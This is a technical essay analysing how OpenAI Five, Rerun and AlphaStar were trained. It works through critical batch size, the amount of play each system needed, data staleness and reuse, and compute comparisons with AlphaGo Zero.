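ΔL_max is the improvement from a step along the true gradient. B_noise is a more exact version of the noise scale that gives more weight to noise in directions where the loss curves sharply. It equals B_simple when the loss curves equally in all directions. A batch one-tenth the size of B_noise achieves 9% of ΔL_max, a batch equal to B_noise achieves 50%, and a batch ten times larger than B_noise achieves 91%. Increasing the batch from one-tenth of B_noise to B_noise therefore makes each step 5.5 times as effective, but another tenfold increase less than doubles the improvement per step.

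Estimating the noise scale takes almost no extra computation when many machines share a batch. The expected squared length of a gradient averaged over B examples is |G|² + tr(Σ)/B. A training system can measure this squared length for the small batch on each machine, then again for the large batch after averaging across all machines. This gives two equations for the two unknowns, |G|² and tr(Σ).

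McCandlish and colleagues concede that the derivation rests on "many unfounded assumptions". They considered only the next step, not the whole course of training, and assumed that each step has the ideal size. They therefore tested the predictions against complete training runs.

### Trading data for time

Over a whole run, the theory leads to a relation between the number of gradient steps, S, and the number of examples the run processes, E:

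(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the fewest steps in which any batch, however large, could reach a given level of performance. E_min is the smallest amount of data that could reach it, using very small batches. Dividing E_min by S_min gives the critical batch size, B_crit. Since E = B × S when the batch size is constant, the relation can also take the form

S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)  and  E = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

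| Batch relative to the critical size | Steps relative to the minimum | Data relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 11 | 1.1 |
| Equal | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times | 1.1 | 11 |

Below the critical size, a team with more machines can enlarge the batch and finish sooner with almost the same total data and computation. Above it, each further saving of time requires much more data and computation. The change is gradual, so a batch somewhat above the critical size can still make sense for a team in a hurry.

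To measure the critical size, McCandlish and colleagues trained the same network many times with different batch sizes and tuned the learning rate, which determines how far the parameters move at each step, for each size. They recorded how many steps and how much data the best run at each batch size needed to reach a set of performance targets, then fitted the curve above. They did this for image classification, image generation, language modelling, seven Atari games and a one-on-one version of Dota 2. The curve fitted well in most cases, although the results for some Atari games departed from it at very small batch sizes.

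A full set of runs on the five-player game would have taken too much compute, so McCandlish and colleagues measured only the noise scale and used the Dota team's actual batch size as a lower bound for the critical batch size. The table gives a selection of their results, in images for the image tasks and in observations for the games.

| Task | Critical batch size: start of training | Critical batch size: average | Simple noise scale: start of training | Simple noise scale: average |
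|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 20 | 200 | 50 | 900 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 1,000 | 15,000 | 4,000 | 30,000 |
| Atari games | 100–1,000 | 400–8,000 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–20,000 |
| Dota 2, one on one | 50,000 | 3,000,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Dota 2, five on five | not measured | over 8,000,000 (estimate) | 100,000 | 24,000,000 |

The noise scale predicts the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten, over a range from tens to millions of examples. That is accurate enough to show why Dota 2 can use much larger batches than Atari, but not to choose between a batch of one million and one of three million. The average noise scale was ten times smaller than the critical size in one-on-one Dota 2 but larger than the critical size for photographs and digits, and McCandlish and colleagues have no explanation for the difference.

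"An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training" predicts larger noise scales in complex games, because rewards that depend on events thousands of timesteps earlier carry little information about any one action, and because games with many heroes and situations produce more varied gradients. It also predicts that the noise scale will rise during training, because an agent learns the obvious lessons early, after which the true gradient shrinks while the noise stays about the same. The one-on-one game is the clearest case in the table, because its critical batch size comes from full training runs and its average noise scale was 60 times the starting value.

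McCandlish and colleagues' figures for the five-player game may not be in timesteps. They put the Dota team's batch at over eight million observations, but the largest batch that Berner and colleagues report is just over three million timesteps. The two reports would be consistent if each hero's view counted as a separate observation, since eight million views from five heroes would be 1.6 million timesteps. The average noise scale of 24 million would then be 4.8 million timesteps. McCandlish and colleagues give the unit only as observations or frames, so both readings are possible.

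They also note that Dota 2's noise scale was roughly a thousand times that of Atari, while the number of gradient steps needed to train an agent was not much larger. They take this as a sign that developers could use much of the additional compute for more capable systems to run more machines in parallel, without making training take much longer. Whether OpenAI Five used its parallel machines efficiently depends on how its batch size compared with the critical batch size at each stage of training.

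### OpenAI's batch-size experiment

After building the final system, OpenAI tested the effect of batch size by training the agent from scratch with different batch sizes under the final game rules. The baseline batch was 122,880 timesteps, and the largest was about two million. These runs lasted a week and covered only the early part of training.

To double the batch, OpenAI doubled the number of optimizer GPUs and enlarged the other groups of machines to match. The larger batches therefore contained new play, not more repetitions of the same play, and nearly every cost doubled with the batch. Berner and colleagues defined the benefit as

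speedup(T) = versions the baseline needs to reach TrueSkill T / versions the experiment needs to reach TrueSkill T

Each version stands for 32 gradient steps, so the formula measures the saving in steps. The saving in time is the same only if a step takes equally long at every batch size, which should be roughly true when the number of machines grows with the batch. They calculated the speedup at ratings of 100, 125, 150 and 175.

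Larger batches sped up training throughout the range tested, but by less than the increase in resources. Training with Rerun's batch size of 983,040 timesteps reached a rating of 175 about 2.5 times as fast as the baseline, using eight times as many machines. The speedup was smaller at lower ratings.

The agents' TrueSkill rating of 175 was still far below the 254 of the version that beat OG, and Berner and colleagues call the results inconclusive about most of the training run.

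The experiment was also limited by its fixed learning rate. OpenAI used 5 × 10⁻⁵ for every batch size because it lacked the resources to search for the best value at each one. A larger batch usually works best with a higher learning rate, because it gives a more reliable gradient, which justifies a larger step. For Adam, the update method OpenAI used, McCandlish and colleagues found that the best learning rate at first grows in proportion to the batch size raised to a power between 0.5 and 1, then levels off. For a batch eight times larger, the best learning rate could be up to eight times as high.

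If the learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ suited the baseline, the runs with larger batches took steps that were too small, and 2.5 understates the benefit of a larger batch. But OpenAI used the same rate for most of Rerun, which had a batch of 983,040. If the rate suited that batch better, the baseline was at a disadvantage and 2.5 overstates the benefit. The published results do not show which batch size the rate suited better.

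Ratings also varied by chance, with four runs at identical settings differing by about two TrueSkill points, and OpenAI did not repeat every experiment. Berner and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in each speedup by checking how many versions a run would have needed to reach a rating two points higher or lower.

### What the larger batch cost

An eightfold increase in batch size that cuts the number of steps by a factor of 2.5 requires 8/2.5 = 3.2 times as much data to reach the same skill. Because the number of machines grew with the batch, it also required about 3.2 times as much compute.

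Berner and colleagues estimate that training an agent like Rerun with the baseline batch would have taken about five months instead of two, if the speedup of 2.5 had held throughout. Under the same assumption, it would have used only about 47 petaflop/s-days of compute instead of 150. For a team preparing to face professionals in a game whose rules changed every couple of weeks, saving three months could easily justify using about 100 more petaflop/s-days.

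With the same algorithm and game, the compute needed to reach a given skill can differ by a factor of three depending on the batch size. Any curve that predicts skill from compute therefore holds only for a particular way of choosing the batch size.

The speedup also implies a critical batch size. According to the formula for S, the ratio of steps at the two batch sizes is

(1 + B_crit/122,880) / (1 + B_crit/983,040) = 2.5

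which gives a critical size of about 268,000 timesteps. Rerun's batch was 3.7 times larger than that. At this early stage, it would have reached a given skill in only 27% more steps than the theoretical minimum, but with 4.7 times the minimum data. Doubling the batch again, to roughly OpenAI Five's typical two million timesteps, would have sped up training by only another 12%.

The estimate is sensitive to the measured speedup. A speedup of 2 would imply a critical size of about 164,000 timesteps, and a speedup of 3 about 393,000. The estimate also relies on a formula that McCandlish and colleagues tested with the learning rate tuned separately for each batch size, which OpenAI did not do. Still, the speedup would have to be more than 4.4 for the critical size to reach Rerun's batch of 983,040.

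### Whether the benefit grew later

Because McCandlish and colleagues had reported large noise scales, Berner and colleagues hoped for a linear speedup, in which doubling the machines halves the training time. The speedup in their experiment was smaller, and they suggested that larger batches might help more later in training, as the problem becomes harder. OpenAI Five spent most of its training at ratings above those in the experiment, so the value of its large batches largely depends on whether that suggestion is right.

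The table applies the formula to several possible values of the critical size.

| Critical size in timesteps | Source of the value | Speedup from 122,880 to 983,040 | Speedup from 983,040 to 1,966,080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Noise scale at the start of training | 1.6 | 1.05 |
| 268,000 | OpenAI's experiment, at a rating of 175 | 2.5 | 1.12 |
| 4.8 million | Average noise scale, if each hero's view is an observation | 6.8 | 1.7 |
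| 24 million | Average noise scale, if each timestep is an observation | 7.7 | 1.9 |

The experimental result falls between the noise scale at the start of training and its average over the run, as expected if the critical batch size grows as the agent improves, so it does not contradict the large noise scales. The hope for linear speedup in early training was inconsistent with McCandlish and colleagues' own figure for the start of training, which was already smaller than the baseline batch.

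Two findings support OpenAI's conjecture. The speedup in its own experiment was larger at a rating of 175 than at 100. In the one-on-one game, where McCandlish and colleagues measured the critical batch size directly, it grew far more than eightfold. For OpenAI Five, an eightfold rise from 268,000 timesteps would put the critical size above two million, large enough for its typical batch to have been reasonably efficient.

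The noise-scale measurement for the five-player game is uncertain. McCandlish and colleagues describe those runs as preliminary and warn that a learning rate below the best value inflates the noise scale. When they reduced the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16 in an image classifier and a language model, the noise scale rose by the same factor, although the task had not changed. Part of the 24 million could therefore come from a learning rate that was too low. The two studies also used different TrueSkill scales (on the earlier one, 50 was roughly the level of the best semi-professional players), so their results cannot be compared by rating.

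If the critical batch size did rise to several million timesteps, a small batch would have been a much worse choice than the early experiment suggests. If it averaged 4.8 million, training an agent like Rerun with the baseline batch size would have taken more than a year and saved only about 15% of the compute. OpenAI's five-month estimate would then be far too low, as Berner and colleagues suspected it might be.

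Rerun became a stronger agent than OpenAI Five with batches of at most 983,040 timesteps, the smallest size OpenAI Five used, so batches of two or three million were not necessary for that level of play. The larger batches may still have saved OpenAI time, but how much is unclear from this comparison because Rerun also had settled game rules and better training settings.

McCandlish and colleagues recommend increasing the batch as the noise scale rises, and showed that this could make training more efficient. OpenAI kept Rerun's batch constant, so it probably used more data than it needed at the start. But the possible savings were limited. Rerun reached a rating of 210 after 15,000 of its 56,000 iterations, so the stage that OpenAI's experiment covered used less than 27% of its compute. If the ratio of 3.2 held throughout that stage, using the baseline batch for it would have saved at most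 about 18% of the total compute. It would also have added nearly three weeks to the training time.

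## Game experience: years, timesteps and reuse

By the day it beat OG, OpenAI Five had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2. Each final AlphaStar agent probably played about 1,100 years of StarCraft II, after learning from recordings of human games. Large batches explain part of OpenAI Five's total. OpenAI's experiments suggest the total was also high because its training method gained little from gameplay that was more than a few minutes old or that it had already used.

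### What a year of play counts

A year of experience is a year of game time at the speed humans play. For Dota 2, that is about 11,700 games of 45 minutes each. OpenAI collected many years of play per day by running tens of thousands of games at once.

Figures for years of play are ambiguous because every Dota 2 game has two teams of five heroes. An hour-long game counts as one hour of play, two if each team is counted separately, or ten if each hero is. In June 2018, OpenAI reported that its agent played 180 years of games per day. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) also gives a figure of 900 years per day "for all five bots", which is the same amount of play counted by hero.

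### Checking OpenAI Five's 45,000 years

After the match against OG, OpenAI put the agent's total at about 45,000 years of self-play over ten months, up from about 10,000 years at The International in August 2018. It also gave an average of 250 years per day, which is exactly 45,000 years divided by the run's 180 days of actual training. Averaged over all 287 days between 30 June 2018 and the match, the figure would be 157 years per day.

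At 7.5 timesteps per second, the total in timesteps is

45,000 years × 31.5 million seconds × 7.5 ≈ 1.06 × 10^13 timesteps

The run's 220,000 iterations contained about seven million gradient steps, so OpenAI Five generated about 1.5 million new timesteps for each one, which is within the range of batch sizes that Berner and colleagues report. The two numbers don't have to be equal, because the optimizers could use a timestep several times or not at all. The relation between them is

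new play = gradient steps × batch size / sample reuse

where sample reuse is the average number of times that training uses a piece of play. It varied between 0.8 and 2.7 for OpenAI Five. With a typical batch of two million timesteps, 1.5 million new ones per step implies a reuse of about 1.3.

The same relation helps to show that OpenAI's 45,000 years are not hero-years. If they were, team play would total only 9,000 years, or 300,000 new timesteps per gradient step. Even with its smallest batch, OpenAI would then have used each timestep more than three times on average, but the highest reuse it reports at any point is 2.7.

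It is harder to tell whether the years count games or teams. In the 80% of games where the latest policy played itself, both sides could supply training data, so a year of games would yield up to 1.8 years of usable team play, or 2.7 million new timesteps per gradient step. With a typical batch, that implies a reuse of about 0.74, slightly below the reported minimum. Team-years fit the data better, but the inputs are too rough to rule out game-years.

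OpenAI Five generated an average of 1.5 million new timesteps per gradient step, but the number rose during the run. Up to The International, the system generated about 840,000 per step, less than its smallest batch, so it must have used each timestep at least 1.2 times on average. From then until the match against OG, it generated almost two million per step.

Rerun trained on about 7,000 years of play, less than a sixth of OpenAI Five's total, but won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. The 7,000-year figure comes from 56,000 iterations with batches of 983,040 timesteps and a reuse of 1.0 to 1.1. OpenAI Five's total, like its compute, includes training under rules and settings that OpenAI later changed.

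Rerun and OpenAI Five used a similar amount of compute per year of play once their networks were the same size. Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days for 7,000 years of play, or about 0.02 petaflop/s-days per year. OpenAI Five used roughly 700 petaflop/s-days for the 35,000 years it played after The International, which is also about 0.02 per year.

### AlphaStar's 200 years and the final run

The figure usually quoted for AlphaStar, 200 years per agent, comes from DeepMind's January 2019 announcement of the preliminary version that had beaten TLO and MaNa. DeepMind trained that version's league for 14 days with 16 TPUs per agent, and each agent experienced "up to 200 years" of play. The agents that reached Grandmaster later that year were trained in a separate run, for 44 days with 32 TPUs per agent. PC Gamer's *How a team of AI researchers took on all comers at StarCraft* attributes the 200 years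 to the 44-day run, which makes the final agents look much more sample-efficient than they were.

Vinyals and colleagues give enough details of the final run for an estimate. Each learner used all its play twice, so only about 25,000 of the 50,000 agent steps it processed per second were new. At an average of 370 milliseconds per step, the amount of play per agent is

25,000 × 0.37 seconds × 44 days ≈ 407,000 days, or about 1,100 years

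These are player-years, because a learner trains on one player's view of the game. Scaling up the January figure of 200 years to twice as many TPUs running 3.1 times as long gives a similar result, about 1,260 years, if "TPU" means the same unit in both cases.

The number of matches provides another check on the estimate. Each agent had 16,000 matches running at once and would have collected 9,250 seconds of play every second. If one side of each match supplied the data, the matches ran at 58% of normal speed. This is plausible for machines running nearly four matches per processor core, and close to the half speed at which OpenAI ran Dota 2. At normal speed, the matches would have produced about 1,900 years of play per agent. The estimate therefore has the right order of magnitude but could be off by a factor of two.

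The largest uncertainty is whether the 50,000 steps per second include the second use of each step. The size of the league suggests that they do. If they were all new, each agent would have played about 2,200 years. The three main agents each added a frozen copy of themselves to the league every two billion steps. The other nine each added a copy when they had beaten enough of their opponents, or after two or four billion steps at the latest, depending on the type of agent. At 50,000 new steps per second, these rules would have produced at least about 1,000 players, even if none of the nine had ever added a copy early, but the league ended with almost 900. At 25,000 new steps per second, the minimum is about 500, which leaves room for many early copies.

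| Source of play | Years | Decision points |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, to the OG match | 45,000 (probably team-years) | 1.1 × 10^13 |
| Rerun | about 7,000 team-years | 1.7 × 10^12 |
| AlphaStar, one agent | about 1,100 player-years | 9.5 × 10^10 |
| AlphaStar, all twelve agents | about 13,000 player-years | 1.1 × 10^12 |
| Human recordings used by AlphaStar | about 37 player-years | 3 × 10^9 |

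OpenAI Five played about 40 times as many years as one AlphaStar agent but made about 110 times as many decisions, because its timesteps were shorter. Counting the five heroes' decisions separately would multiply OpenAI Five's figure in the last column by five. The gap is smaller when OpenAI Five is compared with the whole AlphaStar league, and Rerun played only about half as many years as the league.

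### Human games as experience

AlphaStar learned from human games as well as its own. Its agents first learned to imitate human play in 971,000 games, all from players in the top 22%. At ten minutes each, these games add up to about 18 years, or 37 if both players' decisions count. DeepMind then fine-tuned the agents on the winners' play in 16,000 games between much stronger players, which adds roughly four months.

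The recordings amount to only about 3% of what a single agent later played, and they covered all three races. However, a year of human play is hard to equate with a year of self-play, because the recorded players already knew how to build an economy and an army, whereas a randomly initialized agent plays aimlessly for a long time before it finds anything worth repeating. According to OpenAI, the heroes in OpenAI Five's first games just walked around the map. OpenAI Five used no human games, so its 45,000 years include this stage, unlike AlphaStar's 1,100.

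AlphaStar also kept using the 37 years of recordings after the imitation stage. Throughout the 44 days of training, agents in the league received rewards for following human strategies and a penalty for departing from the imitation-trained policy.

### Why old play loses its value

In this kind of training, the gradient is accurate only if it is computed from games played by the current policy. A game of Dota 2 can take up to two hours on OpenAI's machines, so waiting for the latest policy to finish its games would have allowed only one update every two hours, or about 2,200 gradient steps in 180 days of training instead of seven million.

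Early in the project, OpenAI played each game from start to finish with one set of parameters while the optimizers kept training on earlier games. By the time a game reached the optimizers, its data could be several hours old and thousands of gradient steps out of date. Berner and colleagues found that the resulting gradients were "often useless or destructive".

OpenAI measured staleness as the number of published parameter versions between the policy that produced a piece of play and the one that trains on it. If version N played the game and the optimizers are updating version M, the staleness is M − N. In its final system, OpenAI aimed for a staleness between 0 and 1 by using short chunks of play and updating the parameters frequently.

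To see how much staleness mattered, OpenAI trained agents from scratch in the same week-long setup as its batch-size test. It added a queue to the machines that ran the games, so new play waited behind older play before reaching the optimizers. Only the queue's length varied, and a longer queue made the data staler. Making the data about eight versions staler slowed learning significantly. OpenAI Five's training produced eight versions in less than ten minutes.

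The result surprised the team. They had expected imperfect data to do little harm, because the policy changes very little in ten minutes with such large batches and such a small learning rate.

Part of the explanation may lie in how PPO limits its updates. For each action, PPO maximizes

min( r · A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) · A ),  with r = π(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

Here A is the advantage, π is the current policy and π_old is normally the policy that played the game. The ratio r is the action's probability under π divided by its probability under π_old. Clipping removes the incentive to push r above 1.2 for a good action or below 0.8 for a bad one. With fresh data, r starts near 1 and clipping limits how much the policy changes at once. If the data is stale, r may already be outside those limits before the optimizers use the action, which may then contribute nothing to the gradient. Stale data also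 means that PPO keeps the policy close to an outdated version of itself, and that the advantage is out of date, because it depends on what an older policy did after the action.

OpenAI suggested looking for training methods that cope better with old data. *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021) proposes one that changes only the limit on updates. The method anchors this limit to a moving average of recent policies instead of the policy that generated the play. This makes stale data more useful and slightly reduces the amount of play needed in general. Some of the harm from using old games was therefore avoidable, because it came from the version of PPO that OpenAI used.

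### Using the same play more than once

Training on the same data more than once could reduce the amount of play needed. OpenAI tested this by keeping the number of optimizers fixed and changing the number of machines that supplied them with games. The optimizers reused data more often in runs with a half, a quarter and an eighth of the usual supply, and another run had twice the usual supply. Measured sample reuse ranged from 0.57 to 6.3.

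Using the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning. The run with a reuse of 6.3 stalled below a TrueSkill rating of 75, while OpenAI's scripted program was rated 105. Berner and colleagues attribute the harm to overfitting, in which the network adapts to the quirks of particular games instead of learning what works in general.

If a reuse of 2 halves the speed of learning, training takes twice as many gradient steps, each with half as much new play. The total amount of play stays the same, but the optimizers do twice the work. With a reuse of 3 and the same slowdown, the agent needs a third less play but still twice as much optimization.

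Using fewer machines to raise reuse also meant fewer simultaneous games and therefore less variety in each batch. The samples were probably staler too. Each optimizer's buffer held 4,096 samples, and a batch took 120 of them. If the buffer discarded its oldest samples first, a sample stayed in it for about 34 gradient steps (roughly one parameter version) at a reuse of 1, and about 215 steps (nearly seven versions) at a reuse of 6.3. Some of the damage in the worst run could therefore have come from old data instead of repeated data.

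The run with the largest supply of games, at a reuse of 0.57, did better than all the others after about 5,000 iterations, although it left much of its play unused. The larger supply helped because the optimizers drew samples at random. At an average of one use per sample, about 37% of samples are never drawn and 26% are drawn more than once. Repeats then make up about 37% of all draws, compared with about 24% at a reuse of 0.57. A larger supply also makes a batch less likely to contain neighboring moments from the same game, which are nearly as redundant as repeats.

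Lowering reuse below 1 gave only a small gain and required twice as many machines for playing, so OpenAI aimed for about 1. OpenAI Five's reuse still reached 2.7 at times as the relative speeds of the machines fluctuated, which is in the range where the experiment showed a marked slowdown. Rerun's reuse never went above 1.1, which may be one reason it learned from so much less play.

Berner and colleagues conclude that data quality matters even more than the amount of compute. Their evidence, like the batch-size test, covers only early training, but the effects are large compared with random variation between runs.

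### Playing and learning at the same time

Berner and colleagues compared their normal, asynchronous training with a synchronous run in which the game machines and the optimizers took turns. The game machines played with the latest parameters while the optimizers waited, then waited while the optimizers made an update. The synchronous run's data was therefore always fresh (a staleness of 0), and it used no sample more than once.

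The synchronously and asynchronously trained agents were about equally good after the same number of iterations, so removing the little remaining staleness and reuse had no visible benefit. A staleness of eight or a reuse of two or three, however, seriously harmed training. Asynchronous training reached a rating of 150 almost three times as fast in wall-clock time, because no machines stood idle.

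These findings explain why OpenAI Five needed trillions of timesteps of experience. Its training method could not store play for later or use it repeatedly, so each of the seven million gradient steps required a batch of mostly new data. OpenAI acknowledged in 2019 that collecting this much experience could be impractical outside games and simulations, and named reducing the amount required as a next challenge for reinforcement learning.

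### How AlphaStar learned from older play

AlphaStar's learners trained on stored gameplay twice, so Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind combined three techniques for learning from data generated by an earlier policy.

V-trace, an existing method, gives each step a weight that depends on how likely the current policy would be to take the same action:

ρ = min( π(a | s) / π′(a | s), 1 )

π′ is the policy that actually played. If the current policy has become half as likely to choose an action, the weight is 0.5. If it has become more likely to choose the action, the weight stays at 1, which prevents a few unusual actions from dominating the gradient. To judge an action by what happened many steps later, V-trace multiplies the weights of the steps in between. In StarCraft II, this product shrinks quickly, because there are so many possible actions that two versions of a policy rarely agree for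 long. Many of the actions also have practically the same effect, so the method can discard useful experience over differences that don't matter.

DeepMind therefore used V-trace only to update the policy. It trained the value function with TD(λ), a simpler method that doesn't correct for old data. DeepMind also added the upgoing policy update (UPGO), its own technique for learning from stretches of play that went better than expected. When the old policy later made a poor move, UPGO replaces what followed with the value function's estimate, so that the mistake doesn't count against an earlier good decision.

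In tests against a fixed set of opponents, agents trained with V-trace alone won 49% of their games on average. Adding TD(λ) raised this to 73%, and then adding UPGO raised it to 82%. The tests varied only the update rule, so they don't measure how much AlphaStar gained from using its data a second time, but they show that the choice of rule can make a large difference when an agent learns from old play. OpenAI found that reuse had almost no benefit with its version of PPO in Dota 2, but this may not hold for reinforcement learning in general.

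### Comparison with a professional player

Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that humans need up to 20,000 hours to reach professional level and that OpenAI Five played a hundred human lifetimes every day, PCGamesInsider.biz reported in 2018. The agent played 180 years of games per day, which is 1.6 million hours, or about 79 times the 20,000, so "lifetime" here means a playing career.

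| Agent | Years of play | Careers of 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, to the OG match | 45,000 | about 20,000 |
| Rerun | 7,000 | about 3,100 |
| AlphaStar, one agent | 1,100 | about 480 |

For the Dota 2 agents, the table compares a team's practice with that of five professionals who have each played 20,000 hours. But a single network controlled all five heroes and learned from each one's play, so compared with one professional, OpenAI Five's total would be five times higher, at about 100,000 careers.

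A human player also learns from much that isn't counted in the 20,000 hours. New players can already read the game's instructions and recognize its objects, and they have usually played other games. They also watch professionals, read guides and discuss tactics with teammates. OpenAI Five started with random parameters and learned only from its own games, although its designers supplied some human knowledge through the rewards and scripted item choices.

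The comparison also treats parallel practice as if it were sequential. A human can apply the lesson of one game in the next, but OpenAI Five's games ran side by side, and tens of thousands of them could repeat the same mistake before an update corrected it. Because the batches were large, some of the experience in those 20,000 careers made training faster instead of improving play.

Even after allowing generously for these differences, the agents needed far more practice than people do. OpenAI moved its agent to the latest version of Dota 2 eight days before the match against OG. At its average rate, OpenAI Five could play 2,000 years of the game in that time, or almost 900 professional careers, while a human could play fewer than 200 hours.

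## How the figures compare with other reinforcement learning

OpenAI Five used about 100 times as much compute for learning as AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself Go in 2017. But AlphaGo Zero probably used more in total, including the compute for playing the training games. Reinforcement learning on language models now uses anywhere from roughly as much compute as OpenAI Five to perhaps thousands of times more.

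### The earlier systems

Every system in the table except the two Dota 2 agents comes from DeepMind. DQN learned Atari games from the screen. AlphaGo learned Go from human games and then from self-play, AlphaGo Zero used self-play alone, and AlphaZero extended this approach to chess and shogi. IMPALA is a method for training one agent on many machines, and the Capture the Flag agents played a team game in Quake III.

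The compute estimates for the earlier systems come from Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a database of AI models. P marks a figure the developers published, and E marks an estimate. A blank cell means there is no reliable figure for that run.

| System | Learning compute (petaflop/s-days) | Batch | Experience | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, one Atari game | 0.00003 (E) | 32 steps (P) | 38 days (P) | |
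| AlphaGo, 2015 version | 4.4 (E) | 128 games in self-play (P) | 1.3 million games of self-play (E) | about 4 weeks (P) |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger version | 7.5 (E) | 2,048 positions (P) | 29 million games (P) | 40 days (P) |
| AlphaZero, Go | 1.3 (E) | 4,096 positions (P) | 21 million games (P) | 34 hours (P) |
| IMPALA | 2.0 (E) | | 10 billion frames on 30 tasks (P) | |
| Capture the Flag | 0.4 (E) | | about 4 years for each of 30 agents (P) | |
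| OpenAI Five | 770 (P) | 1 to 3 million timesteps (P) | 45,000 years (P) | 180 days (P) |
| Rerun | 150 (P) | 983,040 timesteps (P) | about 7,000 years (E) | 55 days (P) |
| AlphaStar's league | about 1,170 (E) | 512 sequences per agent (P) | about 13,000 years (E) | 44 days (P) |

Small differences between the estimates mean little. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, an estimate could be wrong in either direction by a factor of three even if it is labeled "confident", by a factor of ten if "likely", and by a factor of 31 if "speculative".

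The DQN row combines figures from two versions. The compute figure is for the 2013 network, for which OpenAI counted five million updates on 32 steps each. The 38 days of play are for the larger 2015 version, which played 200 million frames of each game, at 60 frames a second. Even if the 2015 version used ten times as much compute as the 2013 one, OpenAI Five used over two million times as much as the 2015 version.

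DQN also used each step more times. The 2015 version trained on 32 stored steps for every four it played, so it used each step about eight times. In OpenAI's Dota 2 test, learning stalled when each step was used an average of 6.3 times. DQN could tolerate old data because it learned the value of each action with a method that does not require the current policy to have chosen that action.

Epoch AI's estimate for IMPALA looks doubtful. It lists 1.7 × 10^20 operations and a single processor, but at the average speed of Rerun's GPUs, one processor would have needed about a year for that. Either the total covers many separate runs or the two figures describe different things.

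Epoch AI's figure for AlphaStar, 1.1 × 10^23 operations, is about 1,270 petaflop/s-days, close to the 1,170 estimated above for the learners alone. The figure was lower in 2024. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) lists every model that Epoch AI then put above 10^23 operations. The list includes no game-playing system later than AlphaGo Zero, so AlphaStar was not on it.

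The database's processor counts are also not directly comparable. It lists 1,536 processors for OpenAI Five and 384 for AlphaStar, and so ranks only OpenAI Five's training cluster among the three largest of its time. But AlphaStar's 384 devices contained 1,536 chips, and OpenAI Five's count leaves out the GPUs used to choose its actions.

### AlphaGo Zero's two totals

Epoch AI's database lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 operations. Rahman and colleagues, also at Epoch AI, put it above 10^23, at least 150 times as many. They also put AlphaGo Master, a version from early 2017, above 10^23, while the database now lists it at 3.4 × 10^20.

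A likely reason is how Epoch AI calculates totals that developers don't report. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's data and definitions, Epoch AI calculates them from "GPU-hours or backpropagation gradient updates". Gradient updates cover only learning, but AlphaGo Zero did most of its computation while playing.

AlphaGo Zero's published design makes it possible to check this. The larger version passed each position through about 80 layers. Each layer had 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 weights and applied them at all 361 points of the board, so one forward pass took

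2 × 80 × 361 × 589,824 ≈ 3.4 × 10^10 operations

DeepMind trained this network for 3.1 million gradient steps on 2,048 positions each. At three forward passes' worth of arithmetic per position, learning took

3.1 million × 2,048 × 3 × 3.4 × 10^10 ≈ 6.5 × 10^20 operations

This matches the number in the database, so the entry almost certainly leaves out self-play.

Self-play was expensive because AlphaGo Zero used tree search. Before each move, the program explored possible continuations in 1,600 simulations, and in nearly every simulation the network evaluated a new position. At 150 moves a game, the 29 million games required

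29 million × 150 × 1,600 × 3.4 × 10^10 ≈ 2.4 × 10^23 operations

or about 2,700 petaflop/s-days, more than 350 times as much as learning. The estimate is rough. Self-play games can run longer than 150 moves, and the program did not need a fresh network evaluation when a simulation reached the end of a game.

*AI and Compute* (OpenAI, 2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. That increase is measured from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, which was trained by self-play. AlexNet used 0.0054 to 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, so AlphaGo Zero must have used at least 1,600.

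OpenAI Five's figure of 770 covers only optimization. Plotted on the study's chart, it would be less than half of AlphaGo Zero's figure, partly because the two figures count different work. The comparable total for OpenAI Five is about 1,030.

| Measure | AlphaGo Zero | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar's league |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning compute (petaflop/s-days) | 7.5 | 770 | about 1,170 |
| Learning and acting (petaflop/s-days) | about 2,700, or at least 1,600 by OpenAI's estimate | about 1,030 | about 1,400 to 2,300 |
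| Decision points played | 4.4 billion | 10.6 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Training time | 40 days | 180 days | 44 days |

OpenAI Five played about 2,400 times as many decision points as AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero used about 6,500 times as many operations on each one, so its total was higher. That total would fall below OpenAI Five's only if the count of 2,700 were more than 2.6 times too high. The totals for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar are too close to rank.

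The extra computation gave AlphaGo Zero a better training signal from each move. *Eric Jang*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with the AI researcher, contrasts tree search, which suggests a better action at every move, with policy-gradient training, which has to identify which of many actions led to a good result. OpenAI Five used policy-gradient training. Its intermediate rewards helped, but it had no search to suggest better actions, so it needed far more play.

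Both projects fell below the trend in *AI and Compute*. OpenAI Five beat OG eighteen months after AlphaGo Zero was published. At one doubling every 3.4 months, the largest training run would have grown about 39-fold in that time, to more than 60,000 petaflop/s-days.

### OpenAI's comparison with AlphaGo

Berner and colleagues say they used a batch 50 to 150 times larger than AlphaGo's, a model 20 times larger and 25 times as much training time. They cite the 2016 paper on the first AlphaGo, not the one on AlphaGo Zero, and do not show how they calculated these ratios. Dividing OpenAI Five's figures by the ratios gives the AlphaGo values they must have used.

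| Measure | OpenAI's ratio | Implied value for AlphaGo | Closest match in AlphaGo's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 50 to 150 | about 20,000 positions | 128 self-play games of 150 moves |
| Model size | 20 | about 8 million parameters | Policy and value networks together |
| Training time | 25 | about 7 days | One week on the value network |

All three ratios are reproducible, but they refer to different parts of AlphaGo's training. DeepMind first trained a policy network to imitate human players for about three weeks. It then improved that network through one day of self-play, in batches of 128 games, and finally spent a week training a value network to predict the winner.

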